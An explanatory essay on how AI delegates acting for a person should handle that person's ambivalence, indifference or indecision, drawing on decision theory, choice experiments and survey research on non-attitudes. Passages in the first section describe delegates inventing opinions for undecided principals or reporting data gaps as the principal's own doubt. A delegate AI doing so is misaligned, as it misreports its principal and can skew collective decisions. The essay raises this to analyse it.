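# Should an AI delegate reproduce its principal's ambivalence, indifference and indecision?

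## What it means to speak for someone who has no settled answer

An AI delegate is an AI system that speaks, chooses or votes for a particular person, its principal. Most current delegates run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and infer the principal's views from an interview, past choices or the person's own writing. Often the principal has no settled view on the question. The delegate can then report the doubt, decide on the principal's behalf, or return the question to the principal. Which of these is right depends on the nature of the doubt and how the answer will be used.

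Several kinds of delegate already exist. A digital twin is a language model that uses data about a real person to answer as that person would. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, trained one on his interviews, public writing and internal communications and opened it to more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Start-ups such as Simile and Aaru build twins of individuals and of whole populations to predict what they will do (Low and Duys, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*). Shopping agents such as ChatGPT Shopping Research, Perplexity Shopping and Amazon's Rufus ask a customer what she wants, search for it and recommend items (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, *Beyond expert users*, 2026). Researchers have also tried out agents that negotiate or attend meetings for absent colleagues. Deliberation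 representatives, such as those Anthis, Burke and colleagues built in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), interview a person and then argue for her in a group discussion. That paper cites proposals for software agents as political proxies from as early as 2005. In 2018 César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which software agents take part in politics for citizens, and Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) develops the idea with digital twins.

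Suppose a city wants to let developers build townhouses and apartments on streets of detached houses, and asks residents what they think. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) quotes a real American survey question on this subject, with three possible answers: limit local zoning rules so that more homes are built, keep the rules unchanged, or "Don't know/not sure". The city's question goes to the AI delegate of a resident, Joan, who would have said "I don't know" if the city had asked her directly.

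### What "I don't know" can hide

That answer fits at least six different Joans.

- Ignorance of the facts: Joan cares a good deal about rents but has no idea whether the new rule would lower them.
- A non-attitude: she has never given zoning a thought, and any opinion she voiced would be one she made up on the spot.
- Indifference: she has read the proposal and values the two outcomes equally, so that a promise of a few street trees would decide her.
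- Ambivalence: she badly wants her daughter to be able to afford a flat nearby, and she hates the thought of a four-storey block over her garden just as much.
- Indecision: she cannot rank cheaper homes for newcomers against her street's say over its own future, and the street trees do not help.
- Unwillingness to say: she is firmly for the rule, her neighbours are firmly against it, and she would like to stay on good terms with them.

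The street trees stand in for the formal test of indifference, which asks whether a small improvement to one option decides the matter.

People easily mistake ambivalence for something milder. *Mixed feelings* (Schneider and Schwarz, 2017) points out that a person can hold each of two conflicting evaluations with great confidence, so "she is unsure" is a poor description of someone who is torn. On an ordinary rating scale from bad to good, a torn person may mark the midpoint to reflect both sides, and a person who feels nothing either way marks the same point. Asking separately how good the good side is and how bad the bad side is would distinguish the two, because Joan would answer high on both questions if she were torn and low on both if she were unmoved. (Schneider and Schwarz call the unmoved state "indifference". Economists use that word for valuing two options equally, which is more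 useful when there are two options to compare, since someone can feel strongly about both and still value them the same.) Ambivalence also doesn't rule out a choice, since Joan can be torn and still favor the rule on balance.

Indecision is harder to define. Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one, prefers the other, or values them equally. The undecided Joan does none of these. Often that doesn't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who must choose among five objects and knows which she likes best, so she doesn't need to rank the other four. When a gap in someone's preferences does matter, the entry asks how many ways there are to fill it. There may be exactly one, because Joan has an underlying ranking that she would reach with an evening's reading and some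 thought. There may be several, with nothing about Joan today determining which she would end up with. Or there may be none, as when someone has to compare the destruction of the pyramids of Giza with the extinction of the giant panda.

If Joan has a hidden ranking, a delegate with enough information about her might work it out. But if her indecision could end in several ways, no amount of data will reveal her answer, because she doesn't have one yet, and a delegate that names one anyway has formed her opinion for her.

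Listeners can tell at least some of these states apart. Faulkenberry and Mason (1978), in *Characteristics of Nonopinion and No Opinion Response Groups*, asked 1,551 people across the United States about wind energy and trained the interviewers to sort equivocal answers into nonexistent opinions and ambivalent ones. The people with no opinion had less education, less media exposure and less knowledge of the subject than the ambivalent people, so a pollster who counts them together combines two different groups. Unlike most delegates, though, the interviewers had the person there, answering in her own words.

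People sometimes answer "don't know" because of a problem with the question. *No Opinion/Don't Know Response Options*, a set of lecture slides on questionnaire design, lists cases where the wording is unclear to people or none of the possible answers matches their judgement. Joan might welcome townhouses and oppose apartment blocks. Even if no available answer fits that view, it is settled, and a delegate that reported her as undecided would be wrong.

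### Whose doubt it is

Everything so far describes Joan. Her delegate has a separate problem, which is that it may lack the information to tell what she thinks. "She is undecided" is a claim about Joan. "I cannot tell what she thinks" is a claim about the delegate. Either can be true without the other:

| | Delegate well informed about Joan | Delegate poorly informed about Joan |
|---|---|---|
| **Joan has a settled view** | "She is undecided": false. "I cannot tell what she thinks": false. | "She is undecided": false. "I cannot tell what she thinks": true. |
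| **Joan has no settled view** | "She is undecided": true. "I cannot tell what she thinks": false. | "She is undecided": true. "I cannot tell what she thinks": true. |

When Joan is undecided and the delegate has little to go on, both claims are true, but the delegate has grounds for only one of them. If it calls her undecided it is right by luck. The same habit does real damage when Joan has a firm opinion, because a hole in the delegate's data turns into a false statement about her. (The Joan who would rather not say belongs in the top row. She has a settled view, and a well-informed delegate could report it accurately and embarrass her in front of the whole street.)

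A probability alone cannot distinguish the two claims. If the delegate's model gives a 50% chance that Joan supports the rule, that figure could reflect a great deal of evidence that she wavers, or no evidence at all. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, make this argument about home assistants that adjust things like blinds or lighting unprompted. They want the assistant to work out whether an ambiguous forecast reflects real variation in the user's preferences or a shortage of data about her. The assistant might take a likely action that is easy to reverse if the user has repeatedly shown that her preferences vary, but it should ask her if the forecast is mostly a guess from what other people do.

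The idea applies only partly to Joan. A home assistant can watch someone open and close the blinds two hundred times and record how their choices vary. Joan will face this zoning rule only once, so there are no repeated choices that could reveal her indecision. A delegate would have to infer it from what she has said about housing or ask her.

Labels that look like the table's distinction can draw the line in a different place. The agent instructions in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separate missing facts, such as an order number, from choices that the user still has to make. A user who says "I don't care" or "surprise me" goes under open choices, and so does a user who has to pick between two colours. But the second user may have a firm favourite that she hasn't mentioned. Under the table's division, that is the agent's ignorance rather than her own doubt. Grouping the two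 cases together is harmless when the agent can ask the customer, but a delegate speaking in her absence could not ask.

Some designers have the delegate check its own information. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where agents deliberate for absent users. An agent left to itself joins only the discussions for which it judges its memory of the user sufficient. This checks how much the agent knows, which the table's columns cover, but doesn't resolve the user's own state of mind, which the rows cover. An agent can have ample information about Joan and know from it that she is torn.

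### Reproduce, resolve or refer back

A delegate that reproduces Joan's doubt reports it as it stands. It ticks "Don't know/not sure" on the city's form and, if there is a comment box, might add that she wants cheaper homes and dreads the building work. A delegate that resolves the doubt picks an answer for her, perhaps "limit the rules", because she has backed housing schemes before. A delegate that refers the doubt back sends Joan a message and waits for her reply.

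Reproducing a principal's lack of a settled answer is easy to confuse with abstaining, where the delegate declines to answer because it cannot tell what its principal would say. On a survey form, a tick in the "don't know" box may mean that Joan has no view or that her delegate has no data on her view, and the official who reads the results cannot see which.

Referring back lets Joan speak for herself, but it takes up time that the delegate was supposed to save her, and she may not be able to answer. Saracay and colleagues argue that designers of agents wrongly assume an expert user who could state all her preferences if pressed. Their example is a novice who wants hiking boots. She can give a size and a price, but she can't answer a question about lug depth (how deep the tread on the sole is) because she has never heard of it. A person can state some preferences on request, forms others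 only when she sees examples, and needs a technical explanation before she can form still others.

They tried this on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. All of them asked for examples or an explanation on at least one feature. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after getting examples and in 75% after getting an explanation. This is encouraging if Joan lacks facts, but it doesn't show that participants already had those preferences, and whoever chooses the examples influences the result. Low and Duys describe the same danger in political interviews. A parent who is asked how worried she is about children's mental health online leans towards banning social media for under-15s, but she leans the other way if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. A delegate that appears only to be asking for Joan's view can decide it for her in the same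 way.

### What the answer is for

Sometimes the delegate's task is to describe what the person thinks, as when a colleague puts a question to an executive's digital twin or a researcher asks where Joan stands on zoning. The answer should be accurate, and "she doesn't know" is as good an answer as "yes" if it is true. If Joan is undecided, inventing a view for her is an error, however sensible the view. If the delegate cannot tell what she thinks, it should say that instead.

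Choosing for a person is different from reporting her views, because "she is torn" may not be an answer anyone can act on. Say the rule passes, and the city gives every homeowner until Friday to pick one of two building schemes for her own plot, with a default for anyone who doesn't reply, so that staying silent amounts to choosing the default. If Joan is indifferent, the delegate can pick either scheme and she loses nothing, so asking her to decide would only waste her time. If she is undecided, either pick may give up something she cares about, and there is a good case for asking her before the deadline. An and colleagues suggest several things an assistant might do when a user's preference stays unsettled after long observation: rotate among the acceptable options, take the one that is easiest to reverse, or ask only if the consequences are substantial. Rotation makes sense for lighting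 but doesn't help with a building scheme that Joan can choose only once.

The delegate's answer may also be combined with other people's, as in a vote, a consultation or a group deliberation. Low and colleagues restate a standard from earlier work by Jarrett and colleagues (2025), under which a delegate represents a person if it brings about the same collective outcome that the person would have. When the standard is applied to one delegate at a time, a delegate that invents an opinion can easily meet it. Suppose that of 40,000 residents, 14,000 favour the rule, 16,000 oppose it and 10,000 don't know. If Joan's delegate resolves her doubt and answers "yes", opponents still lead by almost 2,000, so the outcome is unchanged and the delegate passes. But if the delegates of all 10,000 undecided residents do the same, with 7,000 answering "yes" and 3,000 "no", the rule wins by 21,000 to 19,000,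 even though no single delegate changed the result.

The agents' guesses could lean one way without anyone acting in bad faith. Low and Duys warn that agents whose users never return to correct them end up reflecting the company that built the underlying model. If so, their errors would tend to fall in the same direction instead of cancelling out. The city would also lose useful information, because the invented answers would hide the fact that a quarter of its residents had not yet made up their minds.

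## Theory and choice experiments: telling indifference from indecision

A delegate can pick freely for Joan if she is indifferent but not if she is undecided. The two states look much the same from outside, since in either one she says she can't choose, or she takes one option on Monday and the other on Thursday. Economists and philosophers have a formal account of the difference, and experimenters have spent about thirty years looking for it in people's choices.

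### Preferences with gaps

Economists write x ≽ y when a person considers x at least as good as y. If x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold, she is indifferent, and if only x ≽ y holds, she prefers x. If neither holds, she is undecided, which the completeness assumption rules out.

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician Robert Aumann developed a utility theory that doesn't assume completeness. He thought that other axioms of the standard theory also described real people inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. Someone who can't rank A and B hasn't contradicted herself, as someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A seems to have done.

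Aumann kept a single utility function and made it work in one direction only. If Joan prefers x to y, then x gets the higher number, but a higher number doesn't imply that she prefers x. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, used a whole set U of utility functions instead:

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

When the options are gambles, u(x) is the expected utility of gamble x. Their theorem keeps the usual axioms except completeness. Preferences must be transitive and satisfy independence (mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change their order) and continuity (a ranking that holds all along a sequence of gambles also holds at its limit). Any preferences that meet these conditions have such a set U, given a mild technical restriction on the prizes, and the set is essentially unique.

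Suppose Joan has two job offers, and her delegate has to answer both employers. Job A pays 60 thousand dollars a year, and she scores it 8 out of 10 for interest. Job B pays 70 thousand and scores 5. Joan has no fixed price for interesting work. Sometimes a point of interest seems worth 2 thousand dollars a year to her and sometimes 5 thousand, so U contains two functions, u1 and u2. The last row of the table describes a different Joan, who has a fixed price of 3⅓ thousand dollars a point.

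| | Job A | Job A with a raise of 1 | Job B |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 = salary + 2 × interest | 76 | 77 | 80 |
| u2 = salary + 5 × interest | 100 | 101 | 95 |
| One fixed price: salary + 3⅓ × interest | 86⅔ | 87⅔ | 86⅔ |

Job B scores higher under u1 and job A scores higher under u2, so neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds and Joan is undecided. Adding all the prices between 2 and 5 to the set would change nothing, because whenever u1 and u2 agree, the functions in between agree with them. The Joan with one fixed price is indifferent because her two jobs tie exactly.

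Now suppose the delegate uses only one function of Aumann's kind, such as salary + 3 × interest, which gives job A a score of 84 and job B a score of 85. The delegate would accept B and, if asked, would falsely report that Joan prefers it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok make the general point in a September 2002 draft of their paper that nobody can recover a person's preferences from one such function. Maximising it does lead to an option to which she prefers no other on offer, while the full set U identifies all such options. A delegate that keeps one score per option can therefore register a tie but not indecision.

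### A raise that settles nothing

The middle column of the table shows the small-improvement test, which the street trees illustrated in the zoning case. Raising job A's salary by 1 makes the indifferent Joan prefer A. For the undecided Joan, B still scores higher under u1 and A still scores higher under u2. She can't rank the jobs at any whole-number salary for A from 56 to 63. She prefers B at 55 and A at 64.

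Philosophers use the same test to judge whether two things are equally good. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, give Joseph Raz's example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So the two careers are not equally good either.

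A person can fail the test without being undecided, because people can't notice very small differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences illustrates this with a row of coffee cups, each one grain of sugar sweeter than the last. Suppose Joan has a single scale of value but notices only gaps larger than one point. If A sits at 0, B at 0.6 and the improved A at 1.2, she can see that the improved A is better than the original but can't separate B from either. Her preferences are complete but coarse. A delegate can distinguish this from indecision by testing a bigger improvement. On a scale like hers, any improvement worth more than twice the smallest noticeable gap must break the tie, whereas an undecided person can notice and welcome a much bigger improvement and be no closer to a decision.

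An objection that is harder to answer is that the comparison is merely vague. "Bald" has borderline cases, and perhaps "better than" does too, so it may be neither true nor false that the law is better than music. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, holds that the test can't distinguish this kind of vagueness from real incomparability. The philosopher John Broome went further, arguing that vagueness rules out incomparability altogether. That argument rests on a contested principle about comparisons, and Andersson and Hsieh think the published counterexamples weaken it.

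Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equal) holds in such cases, but argues that the options are still comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She supports this with the chaining argument, using the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo as her example. She imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before, and ends with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang argues that a small change in a single respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo.

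Joan prefers job B when A's salary is 55 but can't rank the two jobs when it is 56, so in the two-function model a change of 1 does what Chang's premise rules out. Either the model's "unranked" includes options on a par, or the premise is false. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, attacks the premise by pointing out that "comparable with" is vague. The chain then resembles the old puzzle in which taking away one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. Elson argues that Chang's defence against vagueness covers only one of the two ways in which vagueness could undo the argument.

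The choice between vagueness and parity matters less to a delegate than the length of the debate might suggest, because the table looks the same on either reading. A believer in vagueness can treat u1 and u2 as two acceptable ways of making Joan's tastes precise, and a believer in parity can treat them as two sides of a comparison that has no common measure. In either case, more data about Joan wouldn't produce an answer. A third view in Andersson and Hsieh's entry would make a practical difference. On this view, the options do have a ranking, but people know too little to see it. Joan could then use more information about the jobs, and it would be worthwhile for the delegate to send the question back to her with that information.

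Which job Joan wants is also a separate question from how good the jobs are. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two options are on a par if it is equally reasonable to prefer either one, so Joan may firmly prefer one of two careers that are on a par. A delegate that reports her as undecided because the careers are hard to compare could be wrong about her.

### Telling the two apart from choices

A delegate often has a record of its principal's choices but no chance to ask about hypothetical raises. Eliaz and Ok (2006) showed in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that such a record can reveal a gap in someone's preferences. Many economists had believed it never could, since a person who must choose always chooses something.

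Eliaz and Ok start from the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Roughly, if Joan would accept either x or y when those are her only options, and would still accept y from a longer list that includes x, then she must also accept x from that list. Suppose she is offered jobs A and B and would accept either, whether she is indifferent or undecided. Then add job A with the raise. If she is indifferent, she takes the improved A and turns down the other two. If she is undecided, she turns down the original A, since the same job is available for more money, but she would still accept B. This breaks the axiom, because she would have accepted either A or B before. Eliaz and Ok replaced the axiom with a weaker one that allows this pattern, and built a theory of choice on it. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice*, apply the method to people whose choices vary from one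 occasion to the next.

The method needs a list of every option Joan would have been content with, but an ordinary purchase history records only the one she took. Bouacida, an economist at Lancaster University, tried to recover those full lists from an experiment. He recovered them completely for only 18% of subjects and set bounds for another 40%. Complete and transitive preferences explained 40% of all the choices, and allowing preferences to be incomplete explained no more. Letting preferences depend on which options were on offer raised the figure to 96%. Indifference was widespread. These results are a reason not to assume that untidy choices show indecision.

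### What each state permits

A delegate can choose for the indifferent Joan any number of times without loss. Suppose she holds the improved A and somebody offers to trade her B for it. Since she is indifferent between A and B, she prefers the improved A to B, so the delegate refuses.

For the undecided Joan, the answer depends on the standard of choice, and Andersson and Hsieh contrast two from the literature. "Optimisation" requires an option to be at least as good as every alternative, so the delegate could justify neither job. "Maximisation" requires only that it be no worse than any alternative, so the delegate could justify both. Maximisation seems sensible for a single choice, since the employers want an answer and neither job is a mistake.

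The rule goes wrong over a series of choices. Joan starts with the improved A, at a salary of 61. Her delegate swaps it for B, which is no worse, and then swaps B for the original A, at 60, which is no worse than B. She now has the job she started with, on 1 thousand less. Both u1 and u2 rank this below her starting point, yet the delegate followed the rule at each step. The swaps can continue, to B at 69 and then to A at 59, and after ten rounds in all she has the same job on a salary of 51.

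Broome's remedy is to let earlier choices constrain later ones. He suggests that choosing B over the improved A also means choosing B over anything worse than the improved A. When the original A comes up, Joan has therefore already decided against it and should stay with B. For a delegate, the rule would be never to accept an option that the principal ranks below one she has already given up. This blocks the second swap and guarantees that she never ends up with something worse than an option she held earlier. The delegate is still free to choose either A or B in its first choice between them.

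The rule only works if the delegate remembers earlier choices. An assistant that starts each conversation afresh, or two assistants that handle different halves of Joan's affairs without sharing records, could make the losing pair of trades without breaking the rule. Broome also lets people change their minds, provided they disown the earlier choice. Joan's delegate can't sensibly disown a choice for her, so it has to ask her when an offer would reverse an earlier decision at a loss.

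Other replies to the trading problem depend even more on the person. People benefit from committing to a career, and someone who has spent a year in job B may come to value what it offers, which changes how the two jobs compare. Chang holds that when the reasons on each side run out, a person can commit to one option and so create a new reason to stay with it. If that is right, a delegate that picks Joan's job by coin flip leaves out the commitment that would have made the job her choice.

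Sometimes a delegate can choose well without resolving its principal's indecision. The philosopher Caspar Hare imagined a case like this. Package X gives Joan the improved A if a coin lands heads, and job B with a raise of 1 if it lands tails. Package Y gives her B on heads and the original A on tails. However the coin lands, she can't rank what X gives her against what Y would have given her. But X has the higher expected score under both u1 (79 against 78) and u2 (98.5 against 97.5). Hare advises taking X, and the multi-utility rule gives the same result, so the delegate can accept X without deciding how much interesting work is worth.

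### Experiments on putting off a choice

If people have gaps in their preferences, they may avoid choosing when they can. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, tested this in several studies that let people delay, look for more options or take a default. People put off the decision more often when each of two options had an advantage over the other than when there was only one option or one was plainly better than the other. A person who assigns a value to every option and takes the highest shouldn't do this, because if one product is already worth buying, adding a second can't make waiting more attractive.

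Later researchers ran 40 well-powered replications of this effect and related ones, with 26,703 participants in all, and the results cast doubt on any robust link between conflict and delay. Even where the effect appears, it needn't reflect a lasting gap. Dhar (1997) found that a small difference in attractiveness between options had much less effect on deferral once people had practised making monetary trade-offs between the options. Some of those people may have had a workable exchange rate all along or worked one out during the practice, or the practice may have given them one.

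Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer designed a stricter test. People came to the laboratory for two sessions and chose between a sure gain and a gamble with two equally likely prizes (Danan 2005, *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*). They could commit at once or wait until the later session. Committing at once earned a small extra payment. This is another form of the small-improvement test, since someone who didn't care when she decided would take the money. Enough people gave up the payment that Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete".

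That conclusion also requires that people pay to wait only if they can't rank the options now. But someone might pay because she has a clear preference today and expects it to change, wants to keep her options open, or hopes to think the gamble through at home. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, raise objections of this kind to experiments that rely on delay.

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, compared people who had to choose among real goods with people who could defer at a cost. Those who could defer were more consistent when they did choose. For most of the people whose behaviour did not fit the standard model, a model that allows gaps in preferences gave a better explanation. Some participants also seem to have worked out what they liked during the experiment, so they may have deferred early on because they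 were still forming a preference. The comparison suggests that, for a delegate that learns from past behaviour, forced choices are weaker evidence of what people want than choices they could have declined to make.

### Experiments on leaving it to chance

People can also avoid a choice by flipping a coin. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) gave people the same choices repeatedly and found, in Halevy and colleagues' summary, that their answers varied more when the comparison was hard. This supports the idea that people randomise on purpose. In a separate experiment people paid to randomise, which someone who is merely indifferent would have little reason to do. But people may also randomise without being undecided, because they like to hedge, just as an investor with complete preferences may like to split her money between two funds. In later work Agranov and Ortoleva let people mix two options directly,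 and they accept that either hedging or incomplete preferences could explain the results.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave 55 people, most of them students at Maastricht University, a list of 21 choices between two urns. Each urn held 100 red and black balls, and people won €15 if the ball drawn was the colour they had picked. The mix in urn B was unknown and stayed fixed, while the mix in urn A was known and changed by five balls from one choice to the next. For each choice, people could take A, take B or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", which let a fair random device choose the urn.

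The list is a series of small improvements to urn A. Someone who puts her chance with urn B at exactly 40% is indifferent only in the row where urn A also offers 40%, and has a preference in all the others. Someone who can say only that her chance lies between 33% and 47% can't rank the urns at 35%, 40% or 45%, so she may tick the middle box three times. After dropping people who made plainly bad choices at either end of the list, Cettolin and Riedl had 35 left. Of these, 23% never ticked the box, 29% ticked it once and 48% at least twice.

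Cettolin and Riedl then tested other explanations. In a second experiment, a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, and 90% of people ticked the box at most once. If carelessness or difficulty noticing small differences had caused the earlier pattern, it should have appeared here too. In a third experiment, they raised the unknown urn's prize to €20. About 60% of people now ticked the box at least twice, and they did so in rows where urn A offered better odds, as the theory predicts. Cettolin and Riedl also measured how far each person distorted probabilities. Of the 17 people who had ticked repeatedly in the main experiment, only 3 distorted probabilities enough to explain their answers.

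Hedging is harder to exclude. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), again classes about half of the subjects as consistent with incomplete preferences. It also measures what people would pay for the random device, on the reasoning that someone who likes mixing should pay something for it, while someone who cannot decide should not. Halevy and colleagues note that more general models, with complete preferences and a taste for hedging, can still produce repeated ticks.

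Many of the people who ticked "I am indifferent" were apparently not indifferent. A delegate that took the box's wording literally would record the wrong state and assume it could choose for them.

Halevy and colleagues' experiment separates hedging from indecision by asking three linked questions. People bet on which of two shapes is larger and may mix the two bets. For each bet, they also state the known chance of winning that they consider equivalent to it, and they may give a range. If the known chance on offer falls inside the range, a coin flip decides whether they get that chance or the bet.

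Suppose someone answers "45% to 55%" for both bets. Faced with a known 54% chance, she accepts a coin flip between that chance and the bet on the left shape, and she does the same with the right shape. If her preferences are complete and she likes hedging, she should find an even mix of the two coin flips at least as good as the 54% chance. But the mix wins only 52% of the time, because half the time she plays the 54% chance and half the time she bets on a shape picked at random, which wins 50% of the time. Anyone who wants the prize prefers a 54% chance to a 52% chance, so a taste for hedging can't explain her answers, though indecision can.

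Many of the choices in the experiment fitted the standard theory, in which each bet has a single precise probability. Even very general models of complete preferences with hedging could not explain many of the rest. People often gave such answers in some rounds but not others, and they tended to take longer when they gave a range, which is evidence against carelessness.

Everyone in the urn and shape experiments wanted the prize. They were unsure of the odds, and could have resolved that doubt by looking inside the urn or using a ruler. Joan is unsure about the two jobs because she hasn't settled how much interesting work is worth to her, and she can't find that out by measuring anything. So the cleanest laboratory evidence for indecision comes from people who lack facts, and a delegate can do most to relieve that kind of doubt.

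Estimates of how common indecision is vary with the method. About half of the people in the main urn experiment seemed to show it. In an online experiment where 1,000 people compared money lotteries, 39% of the main sample showed a gap in at least one comparison, but only 2–3% of all comparisons had one. People who showed any gaps did so in about 7% of their comparisons. At these rates, a delegate that asked its principal about every purchase would waste her time on nearly all of them. But money lotteries are an easy case, since all the prizes are in dollars. Rates are probably higher when people must weigh a salary against interesting work, or cheaper homes against residents' say over their street's future.

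## Survey evidence: what "don't know" and mixed feelings reveal

Pollsters routinely ask about subjects like the zoning rule. The choice experiments largely assumed that the principal has a stable state of mind for a delegate to reproduce, and surveys bear on whether that is true. If Joan says yes on Monday and no on Thursday, and has no reason for either answer, then she doesn't have a view that a delegate could report accurately.

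### Opinions on laws that don't exist

In March 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill reported in *Tide* magazine that 70% of people had an opinion on the Metallic Metals Act, which he had made up. People could reply that it would be a good move for the United States, that it was a matter for the individual states, that it was all right for foreign countries but not at home, or that it had no value at all. The story became a classic of survey research, but the evidence for it is thin. Gill's article didn't include the sample's size or make-up, or how hard the interviewers had pushed for a reply. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran many experiments on question wording, later looked for documentation, found none, and regarded the story as an anecdote.

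Better-documented studies found lower rates. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local people about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, and 33% took a side. Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real bills, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, so obscure that hardly anyone could have known them. Between 26% and 31% offered an opinion, according to Smith's (1981) review of the field, *Nonattitudes*. When the interviewers first gave people an explicit chance to say they had no opinion, the rate in these studies fell to around one in ten.

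British figures are lower too. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, turned the two American bills into fictitious British ones and found that 15% of people took a side on monetary control and 11% on agricultural trade. Another fifth to a quarter chose the middle option on the answer scale. The polling company YouGov also asked people in Britain about the fictitious Public Affairs Act, and Jones reports in *The Spectator* that 18% had a view on it.

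These answers are not random, and Smith reconstructs the reasoning behind many of them. For example, people who supported programmes to curb inflation thought the Monetary Control Act sounded like one, so they supported it, though it was about bank regulation. In Britain, Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the agricultural trade bill, and Sturgis and Smith suspect that they took it to be about aid and debt in poor countries. People who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to offer an opinion on either bill, while people who did well in a short political quiz were less likely to offer one on the agricultural bill.

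A delegate could easily make the same guess. If it knows that Joan worries about inflation, it can infer that she would probably support something called the Monetary Control Act, and it may well tick the box she would have ticked. It would then have predicted her behaviour correctly, but anyone who read the result as her opinion of the Act would be wrong, just as they would have been if Joan had filled in the form herself.

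People who lack the facts can still have real opinions. Smith cites a Gallup poll in which 96% of Americans had a view on how important a balanced budget was. A quarter of them didn't know whether the budget was balanced, and only 3% knew roughly how large the deficit was. Some of those views may have been empty. But, as Smith points out, a free-market conservative can oppose a higher minimum wage on principle without knowing the current minimum. Joan may likewise firmly oppose apartment blocks on her street without knowing what the existing zoning rules permit.

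### The same question two years later

Invented laws show that people can answer without having an opinion, but they don't show how often this happens on real issues. One way to find out is to put the same question to the same people again. The agreement between their first and second answers is called test-retest reliability. (Researchers also use it as a rough ceiling on how well a delegate can be expected to match its principal, since she doesn't match herself perfectly.)

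*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse estimated 18 in 20 for members of Congress, but this was a guess based on their voting records, since no comparable panel of politicians existed.

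He also noticed that people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as their answers in 1958 did. If opinions had been changing gradually, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor.

To explain this, Converse proposed a "black-and-white" model, in which some people hold a fixed view on an issue and everyone else answers at random each time. Suppose that 30 people in 100 have a fixed view and the other 70 flip a fair coin. In the second interview, all 30 repeat their first answer and so do 35 of the coin-flippers, which makes 65 in 100, or 13 in 20.

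The third interview can then test the model. The 35 people who switched sides are all coin-flippers, so they should split evenly, whatever they said before. The 65 who didn't switch are a mixture of 30 people with real views and 35 who repeated themselves by luck. About 47 of them, or 73%, should give the same answer a third time.

Converse first tried this on the question of whether the government should leave electric power, housing and the like to private business. He chose it because it was abstract and because little had happened in those years to change the minds of people with real views. The fit was almost perfect. It was somewhat worse on other issues, which he attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds. He concluded that large parts of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians had fought over for years. By his estimate, fewer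 than 20% of Americans had a real opinion on the power and housing question. In a 1970 essay he called the other answers "non-attitudes". He also clarified that random answers needn't split fifty-fifty.

If Converse was right and Joan is one of the respondents who answer at random, a delegate can't predict her next answer better than chance, and it can truthfully report only that she has no view.

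### Bad questions or mixed thoughts

Other researchers looked at the same panel and blamed the questions. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, rejected the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, arguing that a person's answers can vary while the underlying attitude stays the same. Christopher Achen reached a similar conclusion in 1975, attributing most of the error to the questions and answer options rather than to the respondents.

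A little algebra shows how the same data can support both readings. Suppose that everyone has a real opinion, but a vague question picks it up with random error. Let r be the reliability of the question (1 means no error) and let s be the correlation between people's true opinions now and two years later. If r and s stay the same throughout, then:

- the correlation between answers two years apart is r × s;
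- the correlation between answers four years apart is r × s × s.

Dividing the second correlation by the first gives s. If both are 0.4, which is in the range Converse found, s must be 1 and r must be 0.4. So the pattern that suggested to Converse that people were answering at random also fits a public whose opinions never changed but were measured with poor questions.

Converse anticipated this objection. He found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers on it, approaching the stability of party loyalty. They had heard the same questions as everyone else, so bad wording can't be the whole explanation. In later telephone panels by Schuman and Presser, people who considered an issue important also answered more consistently on it.

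But other evidence counts against the coin-flipping explanation. If the people who switched sides had no attitudes, they ought to be less interested in politics and less educated than the people who didn't switch. Achen and Robert Erikson found no such relationship in Converse's panel, and neither did Smith. Erikson also checked whether the switchers' answers were associated with their views on other issues, using a measure that would be zero for random answers. It averaged 0.60 for people who had kept to one side and 0.29 for switchers, so the switchers weren't answering at random.

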